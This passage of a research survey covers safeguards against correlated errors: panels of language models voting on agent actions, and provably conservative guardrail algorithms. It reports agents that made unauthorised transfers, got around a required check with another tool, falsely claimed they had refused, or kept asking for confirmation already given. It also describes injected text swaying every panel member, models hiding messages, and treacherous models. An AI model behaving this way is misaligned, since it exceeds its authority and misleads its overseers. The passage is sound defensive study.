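| Errors made in agreement | 55.5% | 57.2% | 39.0% | 39.3% |
| Under-graded | 1.83% | 2.18% | 13.70% | 13.83% |

On the network records, the heavier forest was slightly more accurate, yet the whole system under-graded more attacks. This is a warning that improving one channel can make a safeguard worse, but two configurations cannot establish a trend. McDonnell and colleagues also changed more than the number of trees between them, cutting the number of measurements from 37 to 30. Removing measurements could make two classifiers more alike regardless of its effect on their accuracy, so the test can't separate the effects of the two changes. The heavier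 system also recognised slightly more of the High-severity records, 74.4% compared with 72.5%.

The hospital test is a cleaner comparison because the measurements stayed the same. It used 20,354 American hospital records of patients with diabetes, and the classifiers predicted whether each patient would return within 30 days, return later or not return. The values in every row changed in the same direction as before, but by very little. The correlation rose by 0.004, while the uncertainty range for the second value alone is 0.270 to 0.296. Retraining the same forest from a different random start might change the correlation as much.

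Shared errors also occur outside network traffic. In the hospital records, both classifiers were wrong about the same patient 1.3 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. But these records are a poor model for a working safeguard, because the classifiers disagreed about 45% of patients and the forest was right less often than a rule that always predicts no return, which would be correct for 60.4%.

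Replacing the nearest-neighbour classifier with a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between classes, had opposite effects on the two datasets. On the network records, the error correlation fell from 0.612 to 0.518, disagreement rose to 23.1%, and under-gradings fell by 0.64 percentage points. On the hospital records, the correlation rose from 0.283 to 0.696, disagreement fell to 21.4%, and under-gradings rose by 3.1 percentage points. As Littlewood and Miller's model predicts, using a different method does not by itself guarantee less correlated errors.

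Even on the network records, diversity may explain little of the improvement. Exact accuracy fell from 79.4% to 72.9%, which implies about 11 extra over-gradings for each under-grading avoided. A second classifier that graded everything higher would also reduce under-gradings, because ARAT always takes the more severe grade. Comparing the pairs at the same rate of over-grading would show whether the new classifier recognised attacks that the forest missed.

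Before choosing a pair of classifiers, McDonnell and colleagues suggest measuring each candidate pair's error correlation and how often its disagreements let the severity rule replace a wrong grade with a safer one. This is good advice and requires only reliably labeled records, but the result may not last because security teams keep updating their detectors. When Asad and colleagues replayed the same recorded traffic through Snort, a widely used detector, the share of attacks it detected rose by more than 19% between the 2019 and 2020 versions of its rules. A team that had chosen Snort's partner using the 2019 rules would have had to measure the pair again.

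## Panels of language models that approve or reject an action

Designers use panels of language models to check AI agents, which are language models that can operate tools such as a payment system or a database. Models on a panel may share many errors even when they come from different companies, because they learn from much of the same public text. The two classifiers that graded network alarms also learned from the same records and shared many errors.

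Before the agent makes a payment or deletes a file, several other models read the proposed action, and each answers "approve" or "reject". An ordinary program then applies a k-of-n rule. If fewer than k of the n models approve, the program stops the action or sends it to a person. A panel can judge things that no sensor measures, such as whether an invoice matches a contract.

Most published accounts of panels in daily use come from companies that sell such panels. Independent researchers have mainly tested models on benchmark questions, so there is little outside evidence on how often panels block payments or deletions that should have been approved.

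### Why a larger panel stops helping

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) tested k-of-n rules with 28 language models. The models judged 400 factual claims, 400 solutions to maths problems, 357 short programs and 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. About half of these proposals were bad. Each bad maths solution, for example, contained one wrong calculation, and the error carried through to the final answer.

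Each model judged every proposal four times, giving 174,384 votes in all. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but they had to answer in one word with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Li and Hai counted any reply without a readable verdict as a rejection, which is the safe choice for a payment.

To describe shared errors, they give each model i a hidden score for each proposal:

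Z_i = √ρ·W + √(1 − ρ)·ε_i.

W is the same for every model on that proposal and might represent how convincing a fake invoice looks. ε_i (epsilon) is particular to model i. Both are random draws from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model approves the proposal if its score is below a cutoff, which depends on how often that model approves such proposals. The latent correlation ρ (rho) is the share of the score's variance that comes from W. When ρ is 0, the models' verdicts are independent, and as ρ approaches 1, models with the same cutoff almost always give the same verdict.

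Latent correlation is higher than φ, the error correlation used for sensors and programs, because it describes the models' hidden scores rather than their final verdicts. If each model is right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37. At that correlation, when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about half the time, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

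In a very large panel, the individual terms average out and the majority's verdict depends only on W. If each model is right with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84 and √ρ is 0.77. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.09, and a standard normal variable is below −1.09 about 14% of the time. An unlimited panel would still be wrong on 14% of proposals, compared with 20% for a single model.

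| Accuracy of each model | Error of one model | Unlimited majority, ρ = 0.3 | Unlimited majority, ρ = 0.6 | Unlimited majority, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 6% | 14% | 19% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The formula assumes a majority vote among equally accurate models. If approval must be unanimous, a panel that keeps growing will eventually reject every proposal, because at least one model will object.

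### Which models err alike

Asking one model several times adds almost nothing. In Li and Hai's data, the median latent correlation between repeated answers from the same model was 1.00. Between open-weight models (those anyone can download) from different families, the average correlation was 0.58 on good proposals and 0.60 on bad ones. These averages exclude models that approved or rejected nearly everything, because their correlations cannot be estimated reliably.

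The evidence is mixed on whether choosing panel members from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. On the first collection, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. After allowing for the models' accuracy, having the same developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points on the first collection and 7 on the second. Having the same underlying architecture raised it by about 8 points on the second.

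Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family. On bad proposals, the average latent correlation was lower for models of the same family (0.48) than for models of different families (0.60), but the two groups also differed in model size and ability. After adjusting for ability and type of task, Li and Hai estimated that belonging to the same family changed the correlation by −0.06, with an uncertainty range from −0.20 to 0.06.

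These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Kim's effects are small, Li and Hai's range is wide, and the two studies measure different things. Kim and colleagues test whether two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong option. For a panel that can only approve or reject, what matters is how often the models are wrong about the same proposal.

Models from different companies can also make the same errors. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. This is another reason to follow McDonnell and colleagues' advice and measure shared errors before choosing the panel's members.

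Studies agree more that stronger models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this on both collections of questions and on a third task, rating job applicants. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its own group. They found that similarity rose with accuracy, even after subtracting the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They warn that this could undermine juries of models.

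A panel of stronger models can still be safer. If each model is right 95% of the time and the latent correlation is 0.8, a majority vote of an unlimited number of models is wrong on about 3.3% of proposals, compared with 14% in the earlier example. But both panels make only about a third fewer errors than one of their members would alone, so the stronger panel is safer mainly because its members are more accurate.

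Letting models reason before they answer may reduce shared errors. When Li and Hai let 11 open-weight models reason first, the latent correlation on bad proposals fell by 0.19 for factual claims and 0.11 for misconceptions, among pairs they could measure both with and without reasoning. The changes for maths and programs were too uncertain to interpret. They found no clear change for the eight commercial models, but had few usable pairs.

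Panel members should also differ from the agent they check. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

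### Setting k from the cost of each mistake

The best number of approvals depends on how common bad actions are and how much each kind of mistake costs. Li and Hai combine these in one number, κ (kappa):

κ = (probability of a bad action × cost of approving it) ÷ (probability of a good action × cost of rejecting it).

The best k is the one that gives the lowest loss:

loss = share of good actions rejected + κ × share of bad actions approved.

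Suppose 1 payment in 100 is fraudulent, and approving a fraudulent payment costs 300 times as much as rejecting a legitimate one. Then κ is (0.01 × 300)/(0.99 × 1), or about 3. If rejected payments go to a person for a quick review instead of being lost, rejecting a legitimate payment costs less, which raises κ and favours a stricter rule.

The table shows a panel of three models that each approve 20% of bad actions and reject 20% of good ones.

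| Approvals required | Bad approved, independent | Bad approved, ρ = 0.6 | Good rejected, independent | Good rejected, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 49% | 37% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 10% | 17% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 6.4% | 49% | 37% |

Correlated errors make a rule requiring unanimous approval eight times as likely to let a bad action through, but they also reduce false alarms, because the models tend to object mistakenly to the same good actions.

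At κ = 3, a designer who assumed independence would calculate a loss of 0.42 for requiring two approvals and 0.51 for requiring all three, and would choose two. With a latent correlation of 0.6, the actual losses are 0.68 and 0.56, so requiring all three is better. At this correlation, unanimity is the best rule when κ exceeds about 1.8, compared with 4 under independence.

Some actions are too dangerous to leave to a correlated panel. Rejecting every action gives a loss of exactly 1, because it rejects all the good actions and approves no bad ones. Once κ exceeds about 10, the correlated panel's loss is above 1 even when approval requires a unanimous vote, so it is better to send every payment to a person.

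Requiring unanimity also creates a lot of work for reviewers. If 10 of 1,000 payments were fraudulent, the correlated panel would hold about 9 of them, along with about 362 sound payments.

Li and Hai tested the choice of k on real votes. They estimated each model's error rates and correlations from half of the proposals, used these to choose k, and measured the loss on the other half. They tried five values of κ, from 0.25 to 4. The table gives the average loss, multiplied by 100, so rejecting every proposal would score 100.

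| How k was chosen | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| From costs, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| From costs and measured correlations | 50.77 |

Most of the improvement came from considering costs. Modelling the correlations reduced the loss by a further 1.73 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.68 to 2.33, though it changed the chosen k in 41% of cases. Both steps together reduced the loss by about 20% for panels that included different models, but by only 2% for panels made of repeated answers from one model.

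Adding members also had limited benefits. Compared with panels of three, panels of 25 had a loss that was 21% lower for factual claims, 13% lower for programs and 11% lower for misconceptions. Their loss was 3% higher on maths solutions, where many of the smaller models did little better than guessing.

A dangerous action can easily have a κ far above 4. If 1 deletion in 100 is wrong and a wrong deletion does 10,000 times as much harm as a delay, κ is about 101. Li and Hai's experiment doesn't show how well their method works at such values, where the result depends on rare cases in which every model approves a bad action.

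### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A group of models can be poor at voting and still be useful as a trigger for blocking an action. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting did not always select the correct answer. When several models were wrong on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

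Manrique and colleagues tested only voting, but their counts show roughly what would happen if a system answered only when all 15 models agreed. All 15 were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5. On the other 205, some were right and some were wrong.

| | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **All 15 models agree** | 95 | At most 5 |
| **The models differ** | 162 | At least 43 |

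Requiring unanimity would block at least 43 of the majority's 48 errors (90%), but also 162 of its 257 correct answers (63%). Nearly four in five blocked answers would be false alarms. At least 95% of the answers that passed would be right, but the system would answer only about a third of the questions.

The false-alarm rate is so high partly because any of the 15 models can block an answer, and two of them were right less than 60% of the time. The error rates of the four strongest models add up to 51%, so all four must have been right together on at least 49% of the questions, compared with 31% for all 15. A panel of those four would stop fewer correct answers but might miss more errors.

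Adding more models would probably not have helped with some of the five questions that every model got wrong. One was about a document that the models had not received. Another was ambiguous, and in two the correct option was "both" or "none", which the models tended to pass over for a specific answer.

The same benchmark's written answers show how a single model judge can cause many false alarms. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and a legal team graded 323 of them without seeing its grades. The two ranked the 15 models similarly, but the legal team rated 41.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while GPT-5.4 rated only 8.8% useful. A system that released only the answers GPT-5.4 rated useful would have blocked about four in five of those the legal team rated useful.

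### Enforcing the block outside the agent

Telling an agent about a disagreement does not guarantee that it will stop. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 17 models with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. Each pair had a sound task and a version with one change that made it wrong to proceed, such as a file dated 2024 that an official register listed as 2025. The best agent handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28%.

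When the flaw in a task appeared only during the work, 74% of the agents' failures to stop came after a tool had returned evidence of it. Agents were also no more cautious when an action would change something. They stopped correctly on 58.5% of flawed tasks that involved a change, such as sending an email, and on 61.8% of those that required only a report.

An agent's own account of what it did is not a reliable safeguard either. In 2.6% of runs on flawed tasks, the agent went ahead and then claimed it had refused. Agents built on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required verification tool was missing. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 avoided a required check by using a different tool.

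The experiment tested single agents, so it doesn't measure how well a panel would judge the same tasks, but it does show why the panel's decision has to control the tool directly. The program that counts the votes should be the only software with access to the payment system, and it should control every tool that could make the same payment. Each approval should apply to one exact payee and amount, so that the agent cannot change them after the vote.

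*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested a checkpoint that runs after an agent chooses a tool and before the tool acts. Code first checks that the request contains all the required information and that the system is in the expected state. A separate model, GPT-4o, then judges whether the user has authorised the action. If a check fails, the checkpoint blocks the action and identifies what is missing, so the user can supply it or a person can take over.

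The tests compared the checkpoint against written safety instructions in the agent's prompt and against no safety policy. They covered personnel records and computer infrastructure. Each cell of the table gives the share of hazardous actions blocked, then the share of authorised actions completed.

| Agent's model | No safety policy | Instructions in the prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
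| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

With written instructions, the GPT-4o agent completed only one of the 24 authorised actions because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The checkpoint blocked more hazardous actions than instructions did for all seven models tested, and for six of them it also let more authorised actions through. But there were only 24 authorised cases, so each one changes that result by about four percentage points. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian suggest that the checkpoint blocked no more than about 91% of hazardous actions because some agents refused by themselves and never called the tool. If so, some of the hazardous actions it did not block were never carried out.

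Some coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, can already require a user's confirmation before the agent takes certain actions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want such confirmations to depend on the task and to cover more kinds of action. Their checkpoint uses one model to judge whether an action is authorised. A panel could replace that model, but they did not test one.

### One text that sways every model

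A panel's members usually read the same material, so one misleading text can give them all the same reason to approve. For example, a fraudulent invoice might say that the finance director has already authorised the payment. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that a guard model sharing the agent's context can be misled by the same text as the agent. This is a reason to expect panel members to make the same errors, though Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian did not measure how often one text would sway several models.

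Even rare texts of this kind would make a unanimous approval much weaker evidence that a payment is good. Suppose nine models each approve 75% of good payments and 25% of bad ones, with independent errors, except that 5% of bad payments come with a text that makes all nine approve. All nine then approve about 7.5% of good payments and 5% of bad ones, so a unanimous approval is only 1.5 times as likely for a good payment as for a bad one. An approval by exactly eight models is about 2,300 times as likely for a good payment, because the text always gets all nine approvals.

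Li and Hai show that the same reversal can occur in their own model when errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. Allowing an action with eight approvals but blocking one with nine would be a risky response, because an attacker who knew the rule could try to get only eight models to approve.

Giving the judges different information is a better defence. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that the guard read only the user's own messages and decide only whether the user has approved this specific action. A misleading sentence in an invoice would then never reach the guard. Their experiment did not fully follow this advice, because the guard received the whole conversation except the agent's private reasoning. The restriction would also prevent the guard from detecting an incorrect total in the invoice.

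Simple checks without a language model can cover some of the remaining cases. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, agents built on three of the models tried to send $5 million by bank transfer, and the transfers failed only because the account held too little money. Text in an invoice cannot change the result of a balance check, although the check does not test whether a payment is justified.

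## Algorithms that act only where plausible models agree

No one can prove that a panel of language models will block a particular bad payment, because its members may all be wrong together. A few algorithms do come with proofs. These proofs assume that the correct model is among those the algorithm compares or, in one case, that enough of the models are safe. They do not assume that errors are independent. If the correct model can veto an action, the others cannot outvote it the way the two frozen vanes outvoted the working one on the A321. It is hard to make sure that the correct model is included.

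### Posterior weight and planning for the worst case

Most of these algorithms start with a large collection of candidate models and give each one a weight, the probability that it is correct. After every observation, the algorithm multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The result is the model's posterior weight. Suppose two models start at 50% each, and something happens that one had given a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3. Their weights become 75% and 25%. If the same thing happens again, they become 90% and 10%.

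In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that plans using weighted world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that follow each action. The agent selects the models with the most weight until their combined weight reaches a share β of the total, such as 95%. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of those models predicts, then chooses the plan for which this value is highest.

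An agent like this avoids anything new, so it can defer to a mentor, which is a human or a trusted program that chooses an action for it. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random by weight, and calculates how well the mentor would do. It defers if that value exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random margin. It also defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

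Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E that a computer could recognise within set limits of time and memory, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time without the mentor is at most

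(1 − β) ÷ (c·w),

where w is the true world-model's starting weight and c depends on how complicated E is to describe.

The proof uses a second world-model that makes the same predictions as the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Both models fit the observations before E equally well, so the second model's weight stays at c times the true model's. If β is high enough to include the second model, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers, even if nobody has told it that E is bad or described E to it.

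This protection requires the agent to be extremely cautious. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, keeping the probability of failure below 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. The theorem also applies equally to catastrophes and harmless novelties, so the agent won't try a new and better route until the mentor takes it. Cohen and Hutter admit that the agent can be computed in practice only with very simple collections of models.

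Pessimism also doesn't make the agent behave like its mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much reward. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is.

### Asking with the probability left over

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an agent that has no rewards and only imitates a human demonstrator. The candidates here are policies, each of which gives the probability that the human would take each action in the current situation. The agent updates the weight it gives each policy only when the human acts.

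At each step, the agent ranks the policies by weight. It keeps each policy whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. In this example, α is 0.1 and the agent must either send a message or hold it.

| Policy | Weight | Probability of "send" | Probability of "hold" | Weight needed | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.050 | Yes |
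| B | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.080 | Yes |
| C | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.095 | Yes |
| D | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.100 | No |

The agent gives each action the lowest probability that any kept policy assigns to it, which is 0.6 for "send" and 0.1 for "hold". These add up to 0.7, so the agent asks the human to choose with the remaining probability of 0.3. Lowering α to 0.04 would keep policy D as well. Each action would then have a probability of 0.1, and the agent would ask 80% of the time.

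The probability left over is a disagreement index. For two policies, it equals their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Policies B and C differ by 0.3 on each action, so their distance is 0.3. With more than two policies, the index can exceed the distance between any pair. For example, if each of three policies gives zero probability to a different one of three actions and 0.5 to each of the other two, any two policies are 0.5 apart. But the lowest probability for every action is zero, so the index is 1 and the agent always asks.

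Unlike the other triggers, this one has no threshold. The agent asks with a probability equal to the index, so it often acts despite some disagreement. This is acceptable because the lowest probability also limits how often the agent chooses each action by itself. If the true policy is among those kept, the agent never chooses an action by itself more often than the human would, and it never chooses one that the human would never take.

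If the agent asks the human with probability θ, asking can raise the overall probability of an action to at most (1 + θ) times the probability that the human would take it. For example, when the agent asks 30% of the time, a mistake that the human makes once in 1,000 decisions occurs at most 1.3 times in 1,000. The factors for successive decisions multiply, so the bound on harm over a long run depends on θ shrinking.

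Cohen and colleagues prove that it does:

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) ÷ α³,

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the starting weight of the true policy. The sum is finite even over an endless run, so θ must fall towards zero, though the agent may never stop asking altogether. The probability that the true policy always stays among those kept is at least 1 − α/w. If w is 1%, an α of 0.01% makes this 99%.

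In a small simulation, the imitator did far better than the proofs guarantee. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator has about half a million candidate policies. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client left, and the imitator asked about 487 times per run on average, or on about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps that call for a recommendation. If the candidates start with equal weights, the theorem's upper limit on the sum for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

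The harm bound is similarly loose. The limit it places on an event's probability under the imitator falls as the event becomes less likely under the human, but very slowly. With two actions, 1,000 steps, and the values of w and α given above, the bound drops below 100% only for events whose probability under the human has millions of zeros after the decimal point. The cap on each action is therefore more useful to a designer than the bound on whole sequences of events.

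Both results assume that the true policy is in the collection and that α is well below the true policy's weight, which is unknown. The harm bound also requires the environment to respond the same way whether the human or the agent chose the action. Earlier proofs about imitation assumed that the learner could start again after a crash, which a car on a public road cannot do. Cohen and colleagues do not need that assumption.

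### A veto by the most alarming theory

An imitator can only do what the human might do. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that could check the actions of any agent. Its candidate models are theories of how the world works, and each gives the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail uses the imitator's α rule to keep the theories with enough weight, and blocks the action if any of them gives a probability of harm above a limit.

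The guardrail blocks an action if any theory's estimated probability of harm exceeds the limit, regardless of how much the theories disagree. With a limit of 10%, it blocks an action when every theory's estimate is 40%, even though they agree perfectly. If the estimates range from 0.1% to 5%, it allows the action despite the 50-fold difference.

The guarantee has two settings, α and δ, the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

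true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the kept theories.

If the true theory starts at 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005. With a small enough α, the true theory probably never drops out of the group, and while it remains, the group's highest estimate is at least as high as the true theory's.

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler rule works. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm and uses the theory with the highest product. A theory with a weight of 0.9 and a 1% chance of harm scores 0.009, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a 50% chance scores 0.05, so the guardrail would use 50%. After enough data, the chosen theory never underestimates the probability of harm, but the proof doesn't give the amount of data needed. The independence condition would also rarely hold, because an agent that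 learns as it acts changes its own data.

Bengio and colleagues tested how much this caution reduces reward, using a simulated gambling machine. An agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times and learns which give high rewards. If a reward exceeds a set level, the machine explodes and the game ends. The actions with the highest rewards are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. The test used 1,024 theories with equal starting weights.

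The results depended largely on α. With α near 1, the guardrail kept few theories, rejected few actions and allowed many explosions. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At values in between, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages the theories' estimates by weight, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The simpler guardrail also had no deaths when its limit was strict. The game therefore gives little reason to prefer the worst-case guardrail to the averaging one, though only the worst-case guardrail has a proof. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, that proof guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001.

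Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when the limit was 10% per action. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93%. A designer who wants to limit the risk over a whole day's work has to set the limit for each action much lower.

The guardrail also has to learn what harm is from records, which an agent might tamper with. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records harm. While the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so the evidence can't favour the correct one. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both. If the theory that predicts actual harm also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

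### Outputs that several generators could have produced

The preceding methods need weights for a huge collection of models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method that needs only a handful of generators, such as language models. It addresses dangers that nobody can detect by inspecting an output. For example, a model could hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture, or a security flaw in a long program. However, a picture with a hidden message is usually much more probable under the model that hid the message than under other models.

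Their algorithm takes k models, a number s of them that the designer believes are safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. It doesn't need to know which models are the safe ones. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick a model at random and have it generate an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have generated that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these figures divided by the average of all k.

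The algorithm abstains if it accepts no output in any round. Suppose there are three models, two of them safe. If the models give an output probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.025/0.03, or 83%. If two models give an output a probability of one in a million and the third gives it 0.5, the acceptance probability is about six in a million.

The central theorem is that, over R rounds, the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. In any round, the probability of generating and accepting a given output equals the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign it. That can't exceed the average probability the s safest models assign it. Summing over all unsafe outputs and all R rounds gives the theorem. It holds for any definition of "unsafe", and the designer never has to write one down.

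More rounds reduce abstention. Suppose two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. The algorithm then abstains with a probability of at most 0.9 to the power R, or 35% after 10 rounds and 1% after 44. After 44 rounds, the theorem's bound on risk is 44 times the risk of the safe models, but another result in the paper implies that with this overlap the risk never exceeds 10 times theirs.

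Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts. Two sources were ordinary runs of one image model, and the third used the same model to hide a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe picture a third of the time, while consensus sampling gave none. With only 30 prompts, however, its true rate could be as high as 12%. The last column below applies their abstention formula to this setup.

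| Rounds | Abstained in the test | Expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 6% |

The zero after four rounds is therefore partly luck. The test was also easy because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the unsafe source gave all its probability to its own picture. Kalai and colleagues call the test a sanity check.

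Separately trained models may overlap very little, especially on long outputs. Suppose two models differ only in how they choose between two punctuation marks. One picks the first mark 60% of the time, and the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 80% for one such choice, about 4% for 100 independent choices, and less than one in a billion for 1,000. Real models may overlap more, because a model that sees one convention in the first half of a text tends to continue it. Kalai and colleagues also suggest having a small trusted model write the output, using short hints from larger models.

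Low overlap is less of a problem for a trigger that blocks actions, because a yes-or-no decision has only two outputs and a payment order has a fixed format. Having s safe models is a harder condition to meet. An attacker who plants a hidden weakness must plant it in more than k − s of the k models, but some texts that make one language model misbehave also work on many others. If all the models are unsafe on a prompt, the output will be unsafe too. Risk can also accumulate over repeated requests.

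A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), describes a version that abstains less often. After R failed rounds, it flips a coin to choose between abstaining and returning one of the rejected outputs. That may suit a chatbot that should usually answer, but a system that guards a dangerous action should still abstain every time.

### Keeping the correct model in the set

When Michael Cohen posted the imitation paper on the AI Alignment Forum as *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), other researchers questioned its assumptions at length. Their main worry was a treacherous model, a candidate that predicts the human correctly until a wrong prediction would do serious damage. Past data can't expose such a model because all its earlier predictions were correct.

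Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked how many questions the agent would need. His example has N candidates, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, not known in advance, all the wrong candidates predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, one wrong candidate differs from the rest, which all predict the correct action. The agent can't tell whether the candidate that differs is the correct one, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano thought w could be smaller than 1 in 2 to the power of 100 trillion.

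Cohen accepted the logic but found the example far-fetched. Most wrong candidates make mistakes early, he argued, so a few observations would eliminate huge numbers of them. What matters afterwards is how the treacherous candidates compare with the correct one. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, sketched an algorithm for the case in which the human always acts the same way in the same situation. If the treacherous candidates have a total starting weight of at most ε and the correct one has at least δ, the number of questions is roughly

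log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

Christiano agreed that this settled the simple case, but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was at least 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). In these collections, a model's weight typically halves with each extra bit in its program. The ratio would reach 2¹⁰⁰ if the correct program were 100 bits longer than a treacherous one, and Christiano didn't find that surprising for programs of a trillion bits.

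Cohen's best guess was that the correct program is shorter, because a treacherous program has to work out what the human would do and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a part of a program is not always simpler than the whole. For example, a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Neither had a proof, and the practical value of the query rule depends heavily on who is right.

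Another exchange in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* describes how the candidates could again agree on an error. The treacherous candidates all imitate the human until the correct policy drops out of the kept set, then all make the same harmful prediction. The agent would find no disagreement, so it would not ask the human. The reply in the thread was that a low enough α prevents this, which follows from the theorem about the true policy staying in the set. But a lower α also keeps more wrong candidates, any of which can make the agent ask the human.

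The theorems do not cover a collection of models that lacks the correct one. In principle, a designer can include every program that runs within a time limit, but no real system could search them all. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a close approximation to the human might be enough, provided it also rarely causes the bad event. They leave the proof to future work.

### Many models, and networks without weights

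Training a neural network normally produces one model, the best the search finds. Christiano pointed out that efficient methods will probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so running all the serious candidates could also multiply the computation by ε/δ. Kosoy expected that efficient algorithms could consider several plausible hypotheses. One of her suggestions was to train a second model to give the opposite prediction and see whether it fits the data almost as easily. Consensus sampling requires a known amount of computation. With three models and 44 rounds, it needs at most 44 generated outputs and 132 probability calculations.

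A trained network also has no posterior weight. One commenter in the thread objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the learner as a perfect Bayesian, one that updates its weights exactly as probability theory requires. The commenter withdrew the objection after others explained that the Bayesian process chooses among models that may themselves be treacherous, but still thought that most of the danger comes from how real training differs from that process.

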